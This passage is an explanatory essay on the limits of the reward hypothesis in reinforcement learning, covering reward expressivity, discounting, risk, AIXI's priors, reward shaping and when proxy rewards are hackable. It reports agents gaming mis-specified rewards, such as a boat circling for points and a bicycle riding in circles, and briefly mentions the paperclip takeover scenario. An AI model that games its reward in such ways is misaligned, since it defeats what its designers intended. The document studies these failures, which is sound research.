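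The algorithm runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows manageably with the size of its input. But the input includes the designer's description of the task, which can be enormous. An environment with 20 states and four actions has about a trillion deterministic policies, too many for anyone to rank in full. The algorithm also needs the exact transition probabilities. And if the rewards must come from a fixed, finite list of values, the problem becomes computationally intractable in general (NP-hard). Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, found similar difficulty in a related problem, where the designer wants to rule out certain actions while changing an existing reward as little as possible. Even finding an approximately smallest change is NP-hard.

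To see how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time for small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Requiring the acceptable policies to tie exactly made more tasks inexpressible than requiring only that they beat the rest. Inexpressible tasks therefore occur outside contrived examples. However, people don't choose their goals at random, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a real designer would encounter one.

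### Several objectives and "Reward is Enough"

In 2021 Sutton, David Silver and two colleagues published "Reward is Enough", which proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward. This claim is about what abilities reward-seeking would produce, whereas the reward hypothesis is about which goals a reward can express. But "Reward is Enough" relies on a single number for reward, and states that such a signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives as well as attitudes to risk. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) disputed this in "Scalar reward is not enough".

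If a reward function is a weighted sum of separate objectives, some sensible compromises are never optimal, whatever the weights. Suppose a cleaning robot has three plans. One scores 10 for speed and 0 for care, another scores 0 for speed and 10 for care, and a balanced plan scores 4 on each. If the weights on speed and care add up to one, the better of the two extreme plans always scores at least 5 and the balanced plan always scores 4, so no weighting selects the balanced plan.

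This objection matters much less to a designer who cares only about long-run averages than to one who cares about each run separately. Tossing a coin each morning to choose between the extreme plans gives an average of 5 for speed and 5 for care, which beats the balanced plan on both. But a household that wants its floors cleaned decently every day will still prefer the balanced plan to breakages on half the days.

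Skalse and Abate prove a more general result about designers who have several reward functions and rank policies by their expected returns on each. If a single Markov reward reproduces the ranking, then a fixed weighting of the separate rewards does too. So, except in degenerate cases, no single Markov reward can express a rule that puts one objective strictly before another, judges a policy by its worst score, counts how many targets it meets, or maximises one objective subject to a minimum on another. The result resembles the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem that a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

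Their result concerns the whole ranking of policies, but a designer can sometimes make the right policy optimal without ranking all the others correctly. If safety comes strictly before speed, a large enough weight on safety does this in any finite environment, because there are only finitely many deterministic policies to compare. The weight needed depends on the environment, and some lower-ranked policies will still be in the wrong order.

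Risk raises a similar problem. Skalse and Abate show that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable runs alike, their returns can differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant. A designer therefore can't turn a reward into a more cautious one by applying any standard risk-averse utility function to its return.

Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. Animals have separate drives such as hunger, thirst and avoidance of pain, and the brain assigns more value to food when the animal is hungrier, so the trade-off between drives is not fixed. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a single reward function can also give more reward for food when the agent is hungry, as long as hunger is part of the state.

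Their practical arguments are stronger. An agent that keeps its objectives separate can adjust when the people in charge change their priorities, and can report which trade-off led to a bad decision. Engineers may also find it easier to write several rewards than one that captures everything. There is a formal advantage too. Miura's *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) establishes that for any set of deterministic policies, there is a reward with several components that characterises it. Somebody still has to decide how the components trade off, and Glukhov remarks in his reply to Silver's team that this decision probably has to come from outside the agent.

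Silver's team supported their claim with the example of an agent that earns 1 point for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help, or even found a pebble-collecting company. Vamplew and colleagues point out that this closely resembles a well-known warning in AI safety, in which a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up every available resource. Even if Silver's team is right that a simple reward can produce great ability, there is no more reason to think the pebble collector is doing what anyone wants than to think the circling boat is.

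### Requirements about what the agent could do

Some instructions concern possibilities rather than events. "You should always be able to return to the start" requires the agent to keep that option open, even if it never goes back. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal, and they show that a designer can express any of them with an ordinary reward in one known environment. For a boat, that means finding every stretch of water from which the current would prevent a return and penalising each.

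But no single reward function expresses the requirement in every environment, unless the requirement makes no real difference. If the current changes, the list of penalties is wrong, even though the instruction is the same. Abel and colleagues prove a related result for their own kinds of task, showing that a task may be expressible by a reward in each of several environments, but not by the same reward in all of them. Glukhov's kitchen robot would have the same problem whenever a parakeet or a toddler joined the family, because somebody would have to check whether the old constraints still worked.

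Modal tasks don't refute the first premise, which requires only that a suitable reward exist for the environment in question, but they do make rewards much less attractive. Skalse and Abate object that a designer must know the environment in detail to list the states from which the agent can't get back, whereas the purpose of reinforcement learning is to let agents pursue tasks in unknown environments. They sketch, but have not built, an alternative in which the agent learns, alongside its main task, how well it could get back from each state, and its reward depends on that estimate.

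### Adding memory, and what it costs

Defenders of the reward hypothesis have a good answer to many of these examples, which is that the state left out relevant information. If the car's state includes which side it used on the previous road, the designer can give a reward of 1 each time the car stays on that side. With a discount factor of 0.99, keeping left throughout or keeping right throughout earns 99, and either mixed policy earns nothing. The earlier proof no longer applies, because the car's choices now affect which states it visits.

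The memory can be small. A reward machine, for example, is a short list of modes with rules for switching between them, and the reward depends on the current mode. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reverses the car's task, so that the two mixed policies should rank above the two matching ones, and proves that reward machines can express it although Markov rewards cannot. The same approach helps the household with the cleaning robot. If the state includes running totals for speed and care, the designer can give a single reward at the end of the day that is high only when both totals are decent. Bowling and colleagues likewise suggest enlarging the state for an agent that should avoid variable returns, since its best action may depend on the reward it has already received.

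The number of states grows quickly as the memory gets longer. With four possible actions at each step, remembering the last ten actions multiplies the number of states by about a million. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that it is reasonable to learn from rewards based on the whole history. The agent must also have access to the memory. If only the designer's computer records which side the car used last, the same action in what looks like the same situation will sometimes earn 1 and sometimes 0, and the car won't have the information that explains the difference.

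Language models avoid part of this difficulty, because the text so far is already their state. A grader that scores a finished answer can therefore reward almost any property of the whole text, including consistency between its beginning and its end. But to use this freedom fully, the designer still needs a rule that gives the right score to every possible run, which is close to having the informed judgement written as a program. The easy result about single policies had the same drawback, since it required the designer to know the right action in every state.

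Memory also doesn't help with preferences that break the first four axioms. However detailed the van's logbook is, one week's entries can't show whether fines average one a week across all the weeks that might have happened, so no payment based on the logbook can express the firm's limit. Giving the agent more memory also doesn't remove the cycle in the committee's votes or make incomparable values comparable. Skalse and Abate apply this to systems that learn a reward from people's judgements. Most of these systems fit a single Markov reward to the data. Where no such reward can express the judgements, the fitted reward will misrepresent some of them, however much data the system collects.

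## Expected value, time horizon and the agent's beliefs

The second premise, that the policy with the highest expected return is the one the designer would judge best, can fail even when every reward is right. Which policy ranks highest also depends on how the agent weighs early rewards against late ones, how it treats risk, and what it believes about the world.

### Looking further ahead

Suppose an agent can choose between 10 points after 1 step and 100 points after 30. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the small prize is worth 9.0 and the large one 4.2, so the agent takes the small one. With a discount factor of 0.99, they are worth 9.9 and 74.0, so the agent waits. The two prizes are worth the same when γ^29 = 0.1, which gives a discount factor of about 0.924.

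Designers often have no preference about which side of that line they are on. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, point out that in some applications engineers discount only to help the learning algorithm, for example to make it converge. The choice between 10 points and 100 then depends on a technical setting. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, observes that any discounting introduces a time scale. For a constant discount factor γ, it is about 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

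Ranking policies by their average reward per step over an endless run avoids the need to choose a time scale. In the original boat race, circling averages 2 points per step, because each 5-step lap earns 10 points. Finishing averages 0, because the single prize of 100 points is spread over infinitely many steps. If the designer removes the points for targets, finishing and staying at the dock both average 0, so the criterion can't distinguish between them.

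A small change in policy can also change the long-run average abruptly. A boat might circle but have a one-in-a-million chance, after each lap, of leaving for the finish. It will almost surely leave eventually, so its long-run average is 0, although for a very long time it behaves like a boat that averages 2. Grand-Clément and Petrik mention such jumps as a difficulty for algorithms that improve a policy through small changes.

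David Blackwell introduced a stricter criterion in 1962. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. In the race without targets, finishing beats the dock at every discount factor above 0, so it is Blackwell-optimal and the dock isn't. Every Blackwell-optimal policy also has the highest average reward, but as this example shows, the reverse isn't true.

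With finitely many states and actions, a Blackwell-optimal policy always exists. The return of each deterministic policy is a ratio of two polynomials in the discount factor, and so is the difference between any two policies' returns. That difference is therefore either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many discount factors. Because there are finitely many deterministic policies, their ranking stops changing once the discount factor is close enough to 1. A policy that is best from that point on is Blackwell-optimal.

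In the original boat race, the optimal policy last changes at a discount factor of about 0.96, above which the boat does best by circling for ever. Under Blackwell's criterion, the designer therefore doesn't have to choose an arbitrary discount factor, but the resulting policy is the one the designer rejects. Making the agent more farsighted can't correct a reward for the wrong behaviour, and here it rules out the only range of discount factors in which the boat would finish.

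It can also be hard to know whether a discount factor is close enough to 1. If the choice is between 10 points now and 10.001 points one step later, the better choice switches from the first to the second at a discount factor of about 0.9999, and a smaller difference in points would move the switch closer to 1. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, therefore assume whole-number rewards and rational transition probabilities when they calculate how close to 1 the last switch can be. They cite earlier constructions in which 1/(1 − γ) at that switch grows roughly as 2^(n/3), where γ is the discount factor and n is the number of states. At that rate, a problem with only 60 states could need a discount factor within about a millionth of 1.

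Raising the discount factor towards 1 makes the standard algorithms take longer. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) adds that a computer with limited precision may then lose the small differences that distinguish a Blackwell-optimal policy from others. In the race without targets, for example, it might compute the same value for finishing at step 20 as for finishing at step 21.

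### When waiting is always better

The second premise also assumes that some policy has the highest expected return. Suppose an agent that doesn't discount can claim a prize once, at any step, and the prize is worth 100 × (1 − 1/n) points at step n. It is worth 50 at step 2, 90 at step 10 and 99 at step 100. No policy is optimal, because the agent could always get more by claiming the prize one step later, but gets nothing if it waits forever.

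Blackwell's theorem doesn't apply here because the state must record how long the agent has waited, so there are infinitely many possible states. There is still an optimal policy for a fixed discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent should claim the prize at step 10 or 11, which are equally good. With 0.9999, it should wait until step 100 or 101. The best time to claim the prize grows without bound as the discount factor approaches 1, so no single policy is optimal for all discount factors close to 1.

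Hutter gives a similar example under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy". An agent earns nothing for working and 1 point for each day of holiday, and working for s days in a row entitles it to s² days off. If it will live for 110 days, its best plan is to work for 10 and rest for 100. If it will live for 10,100 days, it should work for 100 and rest for 10,000. The holiday should start later the longer the agent will live, so an agent that does whatever would be best for an arbitrarily long life works forever and earns nothing, which Hutter calls "obviously the worst possible behavior".

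*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a condition that rules out such cases: an optimal policy exists if the agent's utility is a continuous function of its history. Continuity means that two histories that agree for long enough must have nearly the same utility. The prize does not meet this condition. A history in which the agent waits a million steps and then claims the prize is identical, for those million steps, to one in which it waits for ever, yet the first is worth almost 100 points and the second 0.

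A sensible person offered this prize would pick some late step and not worry about losing a fraction of a point. The designer can judge a choice good enough even when no best choice exists.

### A high average and a poor typical result

Risk can make reward-maximising behaviour unintuitive even when the number of steps is fixed and the agent does not discount future rewards. Suppose an agent starts with some money and bets for 100 rounds. In each round it chooses how much of its money to stake, and a fair coin multiplies the stake by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average multiplier is 1.05, so every unit staked gains 5% in expectation. An agent rewarded with the money it makes therefore maximises its expected reward by staking everything in every round.

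If an agent stakes all its money in each of 100 rounds, with an even chance each time of multiplying it by 1.5 or by 0.6, its expected final wealth is 1.05^100, or about 131 times what it started with. But a typical run has about 50 wins and 50 losses. A win and a loss together multiply the money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so after 50 of each the agent has 0.9^50, or about 0.005, of its starting money. An agent that stakes only a quarter of its money each round multiplies its total by 1.125 when it wins and 0.9 when it loses, so a win and a loss together leave it with slightly more than it started with.

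| Share staked each round | Expected final wealth | Median final wealth | Chance of ending ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 131 × start | 0.005 × start | 14% |
| A quarter | 3.5 × start | 1.9 × start | 69% |

A few runs with enormous winnings account for the high average, as *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024) explains for the same bet. More than half of that average of 131 comes from runs with at least 71 wins, which happen about once in 62,000 attempts. As the number of rounds grows, the expected wealth of the agent that stakes everything rises without limit, while its actual wealth almost surely shrinks towards zero.

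A process is ergodic if its average over many parallel runs equals its average over time within one long run. The coin-toss bet isn't ergodic. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, argue that the expected value of a non-ergodic process is a poor objective for anyone who cares how one deployed agent will perform. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023) formulates the coin toss as a reinforcement-learning problem and likewise argues that optimising expected reward may produce a policy with a negative long-term growth rate.

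Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault in expected value. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) argue in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* that it is, because an expectation is meaningful only if there really are many parallel runs or the process is ergodic, and neither is true for a person with one life and one bank balance. They propose ranking gambles by how fast wealth grows over time, which needs no assumptions about anyone's attitude to risk. Peters later extended this into a criticism of expected-utility theory in economics. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) reject that criticism in *Supplementary Information on "Economists' Views on the Ergodicity Problem"*.

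The two sides disagree less about the bet itself than this suggests. Suppose the agent's reward for each round is the change in the logarithm of its wealth. Over 100 rounds, these rewards add up to the logarithm of the factor by which its wealth grows. Staking everything then has an expected return of −5.3, while staking a quarter has an expected return of 0.62, the highest any policy can achieve. So an ordinary maximiser of expected reward will stake a quarter, provided its reward is the logarithm of money and not money itself. Even the London Mathematical Laboratory's *Ergodicity Economics*, which presents Peters's approach, says that the expected logarithm of wealth reflects what happens over time in the coin toss. *Meetup Notes*, an account of a discussion group that studied Peters's claims, adds that economists generally assume a logarithm or a similarly risk-averse function.

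The bet therefore seems to be evidence against using money as the reward, not against maximising expected value. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't require utility to be money. Skalse and Abate's result about risk-averse utility functions is not an obstacle here either, because the bet has no discounting and the logarithm turns a series of multiplications into a sum.

The mistake is easy to make because money and the logarithm of money rank every finished run in the same order, since more money is better on both. A designer could agree with how the reward ranked every pair among thousands of completed runs and still have a reward whose optimal policy usually ends in ruin. To find the error, the designer has to compare gambles as well as outcomes.

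The logarithm isn't right for everyone either. A bank that ran a billion of these bets side by side and pooled the winnings would probably end up with about 131 times its money, and it would be right to stake everything. The coin and the payouts are the same for the bank and the single gambler, so an engineer can't work out the right reward from the environment alone.

### AIXI and what it means to be optimal

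Even after its rewards, discounting and attitude to risk are settled, the agent still has to predict what its actions will do. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter first described in 2000, is an ambitious attempt to specify how it should do this. AIXI starts with no specific knowledge of its environment and assumes only that some computer program could generate that environment.

AIXI considers every possible program as a hypothesis about the world. At each step it discards the programs that would not have produced the observations and rewards it has received so far, given the actions it took. It then ranks each plan for the rest of its life by this sum:

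value of a plan = the sum, over all the remaining programs, of 2^(−length of the program in bits) × the total future reward that the program predicts for the plan.

AIXI takes the first action of the best plan, sees what happens, then plans again. The factor 2^(−length) is its prior, the weight it gives each hypothesis before seeing any evidence. A program 10 bits shorter than another starts with about a thousand times the weight, so AIXI favours simple explanations. No computer can carry out the full calculation, but researchers have built rough approximations. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes one that learned simple games, including noughts and crosses and Pac-Man, without being told the rules.

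In 2003 Hutter claimed to have strong arguments that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". This can't mean that AIXI does best in every environment, as his own paper shows with an example of two worlds in which the agent's first action is either 0 or 1. In one world, action 0 leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, and action 1 leads to no reward ever again. In the other, the effects are reversed. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in must therefore choose an action that earns every later reward in one world and none in the other.

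AIXI has the highest expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with each environment weighted by the prior. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter, calls this "the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal". AIXI is defined as the agent that maximises this average, so how much the claim matters depends on the prior.

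### Bad priors

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In this theory the language is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and there are infinitely many such machines. Leike and Hutter (2015) asked how much the choice of machine matters in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, and described their results as "entirely negative".

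Leike and Hutter's main construction is the dogmatic prior. It starts with any computable policy, however bad, called the dogma. They define an environment that behaves as AIXI would ordinarily expect while the agent follows the dogma, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates from it. They then choose a machine on which this environment has a very short program, so that it starts with a large share of the prior weight.

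Suppose rewards are scaled so that every policy's value lies between 0 and 1, and the punishing environment has about 95% of the weight. Disobeying then has an expected value of at most 0.048, even if it would bring the maximum reward in every other environment. So AIXI obeys as long as it expects a value above 0.05 from following the dogma. It also never finds out that it is wrong, because while it obeys, the punishing environment and the ordinary ones predict exactly the same observations, and nothing it sees can change the 95% weight.

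An agent with such a prior can do worse than chance. If the task is to predict a sequence of bits and following the dogma gets only every third bit right, AIXI will get a third of them right, while guessing at random would get half on average. AIXI can also get stuck in any loop that gives enough reward. If the designer of the boat race raised the reward for finishing until finishing was the best policy, a boat with a suitable dogma would still circle forever, because it expects no reward once it leaves the loop. The rewards are right and the boat maximises expected return given its beliefs, but a designer who knows that the channel is safe would not call its behaviour optimal.

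Leike and Hutter also construct an indifference prior for agents with a limited lifespan. This prior makes everything AIXI observes during its life independent of its actions, so every policy is optimal and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

These results undermine the other claims made for AIXI too. Hutter had proved that it is Pareto-optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that this is true of every policy. For any policy and any challenger, there is a computable environment that waits until the two first act differently, then rewards the policy for ever and gives the challenger nothing. Their verdicts on the main senses of "optimal" are as follows:

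| Sense of "optimal", for an unknown computable environment | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Best policy for the actual environment | The agent would have to know the environment in advance |
| Pareto-optimal | True of every policy |
| Highest average reward over all environments | True of AIXI only under its own prior |
| Performance approaches the best possible and stays there | No agent can achieve this everywhere |
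| Average shortfall from the best possible shrinks to zero | Another agent, BayesExp, achieves this; AIXI does not |

The average in the third row is also a proposed measure of intelligence, but its scores depend on the choice of universal Turing machine. An AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum when measured with another, and there is a machine for which doing nothing scores close to the maximum.

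Leike and Hutter agree that these machines are unnatural. A natural one might cause no trouble, but nobody has managed to define one. An obvious test is whether a short program can translate between the suspect machine and an ordinary one. The machine behind the dogmatic prior in the example above can pass this test, because translating in one direction takes at most 5 bits and in the other little more than a description of the dogma, which may be very simple. The test also requires someone to choose the ordinary machine.

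In pure prediction, where the agent's actions don't affect what it sees, it is largely true that evidence eventually overwhelms any prior. Changing the machine that defines the prior changes the limit on the total number of errors only by a constant. This constant is finite, but *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that it may be large, because it grows exponentially with the length of the program that translates between the machines. An agent that acts sees the results only of the actions it takes. AIXI therefore learns to predict how well its own policy will do, but it may never learn how well the alternatives would have done.

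Genewein and colleagues say that AIXI handles the trade-off between exploration and exploitation "automatically, or rather, implicitly", because it explores whenever it expects the information to increase its future reward. That is right, but what it expects depends on its prior, and a dogmatic prior can stop it from exploring at all. They accept that the choice of universal Turing machine, which determines the prior, may matter in practice, and suggest training an approximate version of AIXI on as much relevant data as possible. This would replace the arbitrary prior with one based on experience, though the agent could still be wrong about actions that its data doesn't cover.

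The agent's performance does approach the best possible if it considers only Markov decision processes in which no mistake is permanent, and looks further ahead as it ages. The punishing environment isn't in this class, because mistakes there are permanent. For environments in general, the remedy is to make the agent explore more than its beliefs make worthwhile. BayesExp does this, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a time as if it were true.

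Forced exploration would correct the boat's dogmatic belief, but Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp has to try actions that it knows are very likely to lose reward or be dangerous. Its guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because it compares the agent only with the best that any policy could do from the agent's current position. A boat that wrecked itself while exploring would still meet that standard, because no policy could do better with a wrecked boat.

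## Conditions under which two reward functions agree exactly

Designers rarely give an agent the true reward unchanged. They rescale it to suit the learning algorithm, add bonuses to guide the agent, or leave out whatever is hard to measure. Only a few kinds of change provably preserve the ranking of all policies, and under these the third premise, that the reward in use agrees with the true one, still holds exactly.

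### Changes that keep every policy in its place

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, such as 3, multiplies every policy's return by that number, so the policies stay in the same order. Adding the same number to every reward also preserves the order if every run lasts equally long. For example, if runs never end and the discount factor is 0.99, a bonus of 1 point per step raises every return by 100.

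Adding a constant to the reward at each step can change the best policy when runs differ in length. In the boat race, under the reward that matched the designer's ranking, finishing is worth about 82, staying at the dock 0 and circling −19. If the designer adds 2 points per step but stops when the race ends, a boat that finishes collects them only up to step 20, while a boat that doesn't finish collects them forever. Finishing is then worth about 120, circling 181 and staying at the dock 200, so the boat does best by never leaving. A large enough penalty per step instead makes the boat end the race as soon as it can, even by sinking if that counts as an end. To keep the ranking intact, the designer has to keep adding the constant after the race ends.

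Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a much larger family of safe changes, now known as potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the following to the reward for each move from a state s to a state s′:

shaping reward = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

The designer can choose any potentials. Roughly speaking, the agent earns points for moving to a state with a higher potential and pays them back when it returns. Over the first three moves of a run, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

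[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials of the states in between cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount. As the run gets longer, the factor in front of the last potential shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. That amount depends only on where the run starts, so shaping changes every policy's return equally and preserves the order of all the policies, which is agreement in the strong form. Adding a constant is a special case. With a discount of 0.99, a potential of −100 in every state adds 0.99 × (−100) + 100, or 1 point, at every step.

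### A boat with a potential, and a bicycle without one

Suppose the designer of the boat race keeps the prize of 100, drops the points for targets, and wants another way to encourage the boat down the channel. The course is 20 steps long. Let the potential be 5 times the boat's distance from the start, measured in steps, so that it rises from 0 at the start to 95 one step before the finish line. At the line itself, the potential is 0.

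The boat then earns 0.99 × 5 − 0 = 4.95 points for its first step forward and 4.05 for its nineteenth. On the last step it loses its potential of 95 and wins the prize of 100. After discounting, the earlier rewards exactly offset the 95, so finishing is still worth 82 points. If a lap of the loop takes the boat two steps forward, one across and two back, the five moves earn 4.95, 4.90, −0.10, −5.05 and −5 points, which sum to exactly zero after discounting.

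A simpler bonus, 5 points for every step forward and nothing for a step back, looks almost the same but has a very different result:

| Policy | Prize only | Prize and 5 points per step forward | Prize and potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing | 82 | 172 | 82 |
| Circling | 0 | 201 | 0 |
| Staying at the dock | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes training an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm made the mistake of rewarding the agent for riding towards the goal without punishing it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting reward on the half of each circle that brought it closer to the goal.

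Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the work of Ng and colleagues, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the bicycle's problem to four positions in a row. Every move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100, with no discounting. Moving one place forward and one place back therefore loses 2 points. If the designer adds 3 points for each forward move, the same round trip earns 1 point, and the agent can repeat it for ever. If the designer instead gives the positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a forward move still earns 3 extra points, but a backward move loses an extra 3, so the round trip again loses 2.

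The states in which a run ends need special care. The designer of the boat race set the potential at the finish line to zero because, if the potential kept its value wherever a run ended, a boat that sank halfway down the course would keep the points it had earned for getting there. Sinking would then score higher than staying at the dock.

Ng and colleagues also show that the condition is in a sense necessary. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any change that is neither positive scaling nor derived from a potential may alter the optimal policy. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) describes scaling and shaping as changes that keep the optimal policies the same under any transition probabilities. A designer who knows the environment can also use other changes. For example, raising the prize in the original boat race to 300 points is neither scaling nor shaping, but it makes finishing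 the best policy on that course. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* extends the result of Ng and colleagues to the full set of changes that preserve optimal policies.

Shaping is useful because it can bring distant rewards closer. If the potential of each state were the best return achievable from it, the agent could find the best action by looking one step ahead. Nobody knows those returns before solving the task, but a rough estimate may help. In one experiment Klassen describes, an agent crosses a grid on which each attempted move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. The number of steps left is estimated as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and the potential is the negative of that estimate. In another, the agent must collect numbered flags in order, and the potential rises with each flag. The state records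 which flags the agent already has, so the agent can't earn points from the same flag repeatedly, as the CoastRunners boat did from its three targets.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* explains why the guidance is harmless. Many learning algorithms keep a running estimate of how good each action is in each state. A learner that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but has the potentials added to its initial estimates. Shaping therefore gives the agent a better or worse first guess, which can still affect what it does if training stops early, since a bad guess takes time to correct.

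Engineers often use bonuses that lack this guarantee. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that several studies found faster learning with potential-based shaping, but mostly in small problems such as grids, and that most successes in robotics came from simpler bonuses that can change the best policy. The Lego-stacking arm was trained with such bonuses, and some arms kept holding the brick instead of stacking it. A potential-based bonus gives no reward for standing still in a promising position, and with a discount factor of 0.99 it subtracts 1% of the potential per step.

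But shaping preserves the original reward, including its mistakes, so that reward has to be right already. If the designer had added the progress potential to the original race, with 10 points per target, circling would still have been worth 194 and finishing 82.

### When leaving something out is safe

Most proxies differ from the true reward because the designer has left something out. Skalse and colleagues ask when such an omission leaves the two reward functions unhackable, meaning they never rank two policies in opposite orders. Ties are allowed, so one function may give the same return to policies that the other ranks differently. Equivalent functions are therefore unhackable, and so is any function paired with a trivial one, which gives every policy the same return.

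Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a household robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its return is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans. The rewards are listed in the same order as the rooms, so (1, 1, 1) means 1 point for each room. If the robot never randomises, it has eight possible policies.

Suppose the true reward for cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is (1, 1, 1), and the designer forgets the kitchen, so the proxy is (1, 1, 0). This proxy never reverses the true ranking of two policies. A policy that scores higher on the proxy leads by at least 1 point on the attic and bedroom combined, and it can lose at most 1 point on the kitchen, so at worst the two policies tie on the true reward. If the designer forgets the bedroom as well, the proxy is (1, 0, 0), which ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both other rooms,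 while the true reward ranks them the other way round.

The designer might instead remember every room but ignore how much each one matters. The proxy (1, 1, 1) is safe if the true reward is (1, 1.5, 2), because even the two least important rooms are worth 2.5 together, more than any single room. If the true reward is (1, 1.5, 3), the proxy is unsafe, because the kitchen alone is worth more than the attic and bedroom together and the proxy ranks them in the opposite order. Since the proxy is the same in both cases, a designer can't tell whether it is safe by inspecting it alone. Skalse and colleagues suggest, as a rough guide, that a designer can leave out details if all the omitted details together matter less than any one that remains.

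| True reward | Proxy | Reversed pair? | Rooms cleaned by the proxy's best policies | Their true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | no | attic and bedroom, kitchen optional | 2 or 3 out of 3 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | yes | attic, other rooms optional | 1 to 3 out of 3 |
| (1, 1.5, 2) | (1, 1, 1) | no | all three | 4.5 out of 4.5 |
| (1, 1.5, 3) | (1, 1, 1) | yes | all three | 5.5 out of 5.5 |

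The true returns in the table show that an unhackable proxy can lead to bad results and a hackable one to good results. An unhackable proxy never ranks the worse of two policies above the better one, but it may rank them equally. The proxy that omits the kitchen is unhackable, and because it gives no reward for cleaning the kitchen, a robot that maximises it perfectly may leave the kitchen dirty. The proxy that undervalues the kitchen is hackable, but a robot that maximises it cleans the whole house. The reversed pair does harm only if something stops the robot from cleaning everything. For example, if its battery lasts long enough for either the attic and bedroom or the kitchen, but not both, it will clean the attic and bedroom when it should clean the kitchen.

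A simplification is a proxy that ties some policies the true reward ranks differently, keeps all the true reward's ties, and reverses none of its rankings. The proxy (1, 1, 1) is a simplification of (1, 1.5, 2). But (1, 1, 0) isn't a simplification of (1, 1, 1), although it looks simpler, because it gives more reward for a clean attic than for a clean kitchen, and the true reward gives the same for both. The only simplification of (1, 1, 1) is the trivial one, (0, 0, 0), which ties all policies. Any proxy that keeps the ties of (1, 1, 1) must give the same reward for all three rooms. If that reward is positive, the proxy ranks the policies exactly as (1, 1, 1) does, and if it is negative, the proxy reverses the ranking.

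Making two outcomes tie can also create other ties that the designer doesn't want. Suppose the attic doesn't matter to the designer once the other two rooms are clean. Because the robot's return is a sum, the designer can only express this by making the attic worth nothing. The robot then has no reason to clean the attic even when the other rooms are dirty.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

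The safe examples above depend on the robot never randomising. The true reward is again (1, 1, 1) and the proxy is (1, 1, 0). One robot cleans only the kitchen every day. Another rolls a die each morning, cleans the whole house if it rolls a six, and otherwise does nothing. The first earns a true reward of 1 a day and the second averages 0.5. But on the proxy the first earns 0 and the second averages 0.33, so the proxy ranks the two robots in the opposite order.

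In their main theorem, Skalse and colleagues prove that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, if a set of policies contains an open set, then any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on that set are equivalent on it. A set of policies contains an open set if it includes some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are only slightly different. The set of all policies meets this condition, so if the proxy and the true reward each rank some policy above another, they either rank all policies identically or rank some pair in opposite orders.

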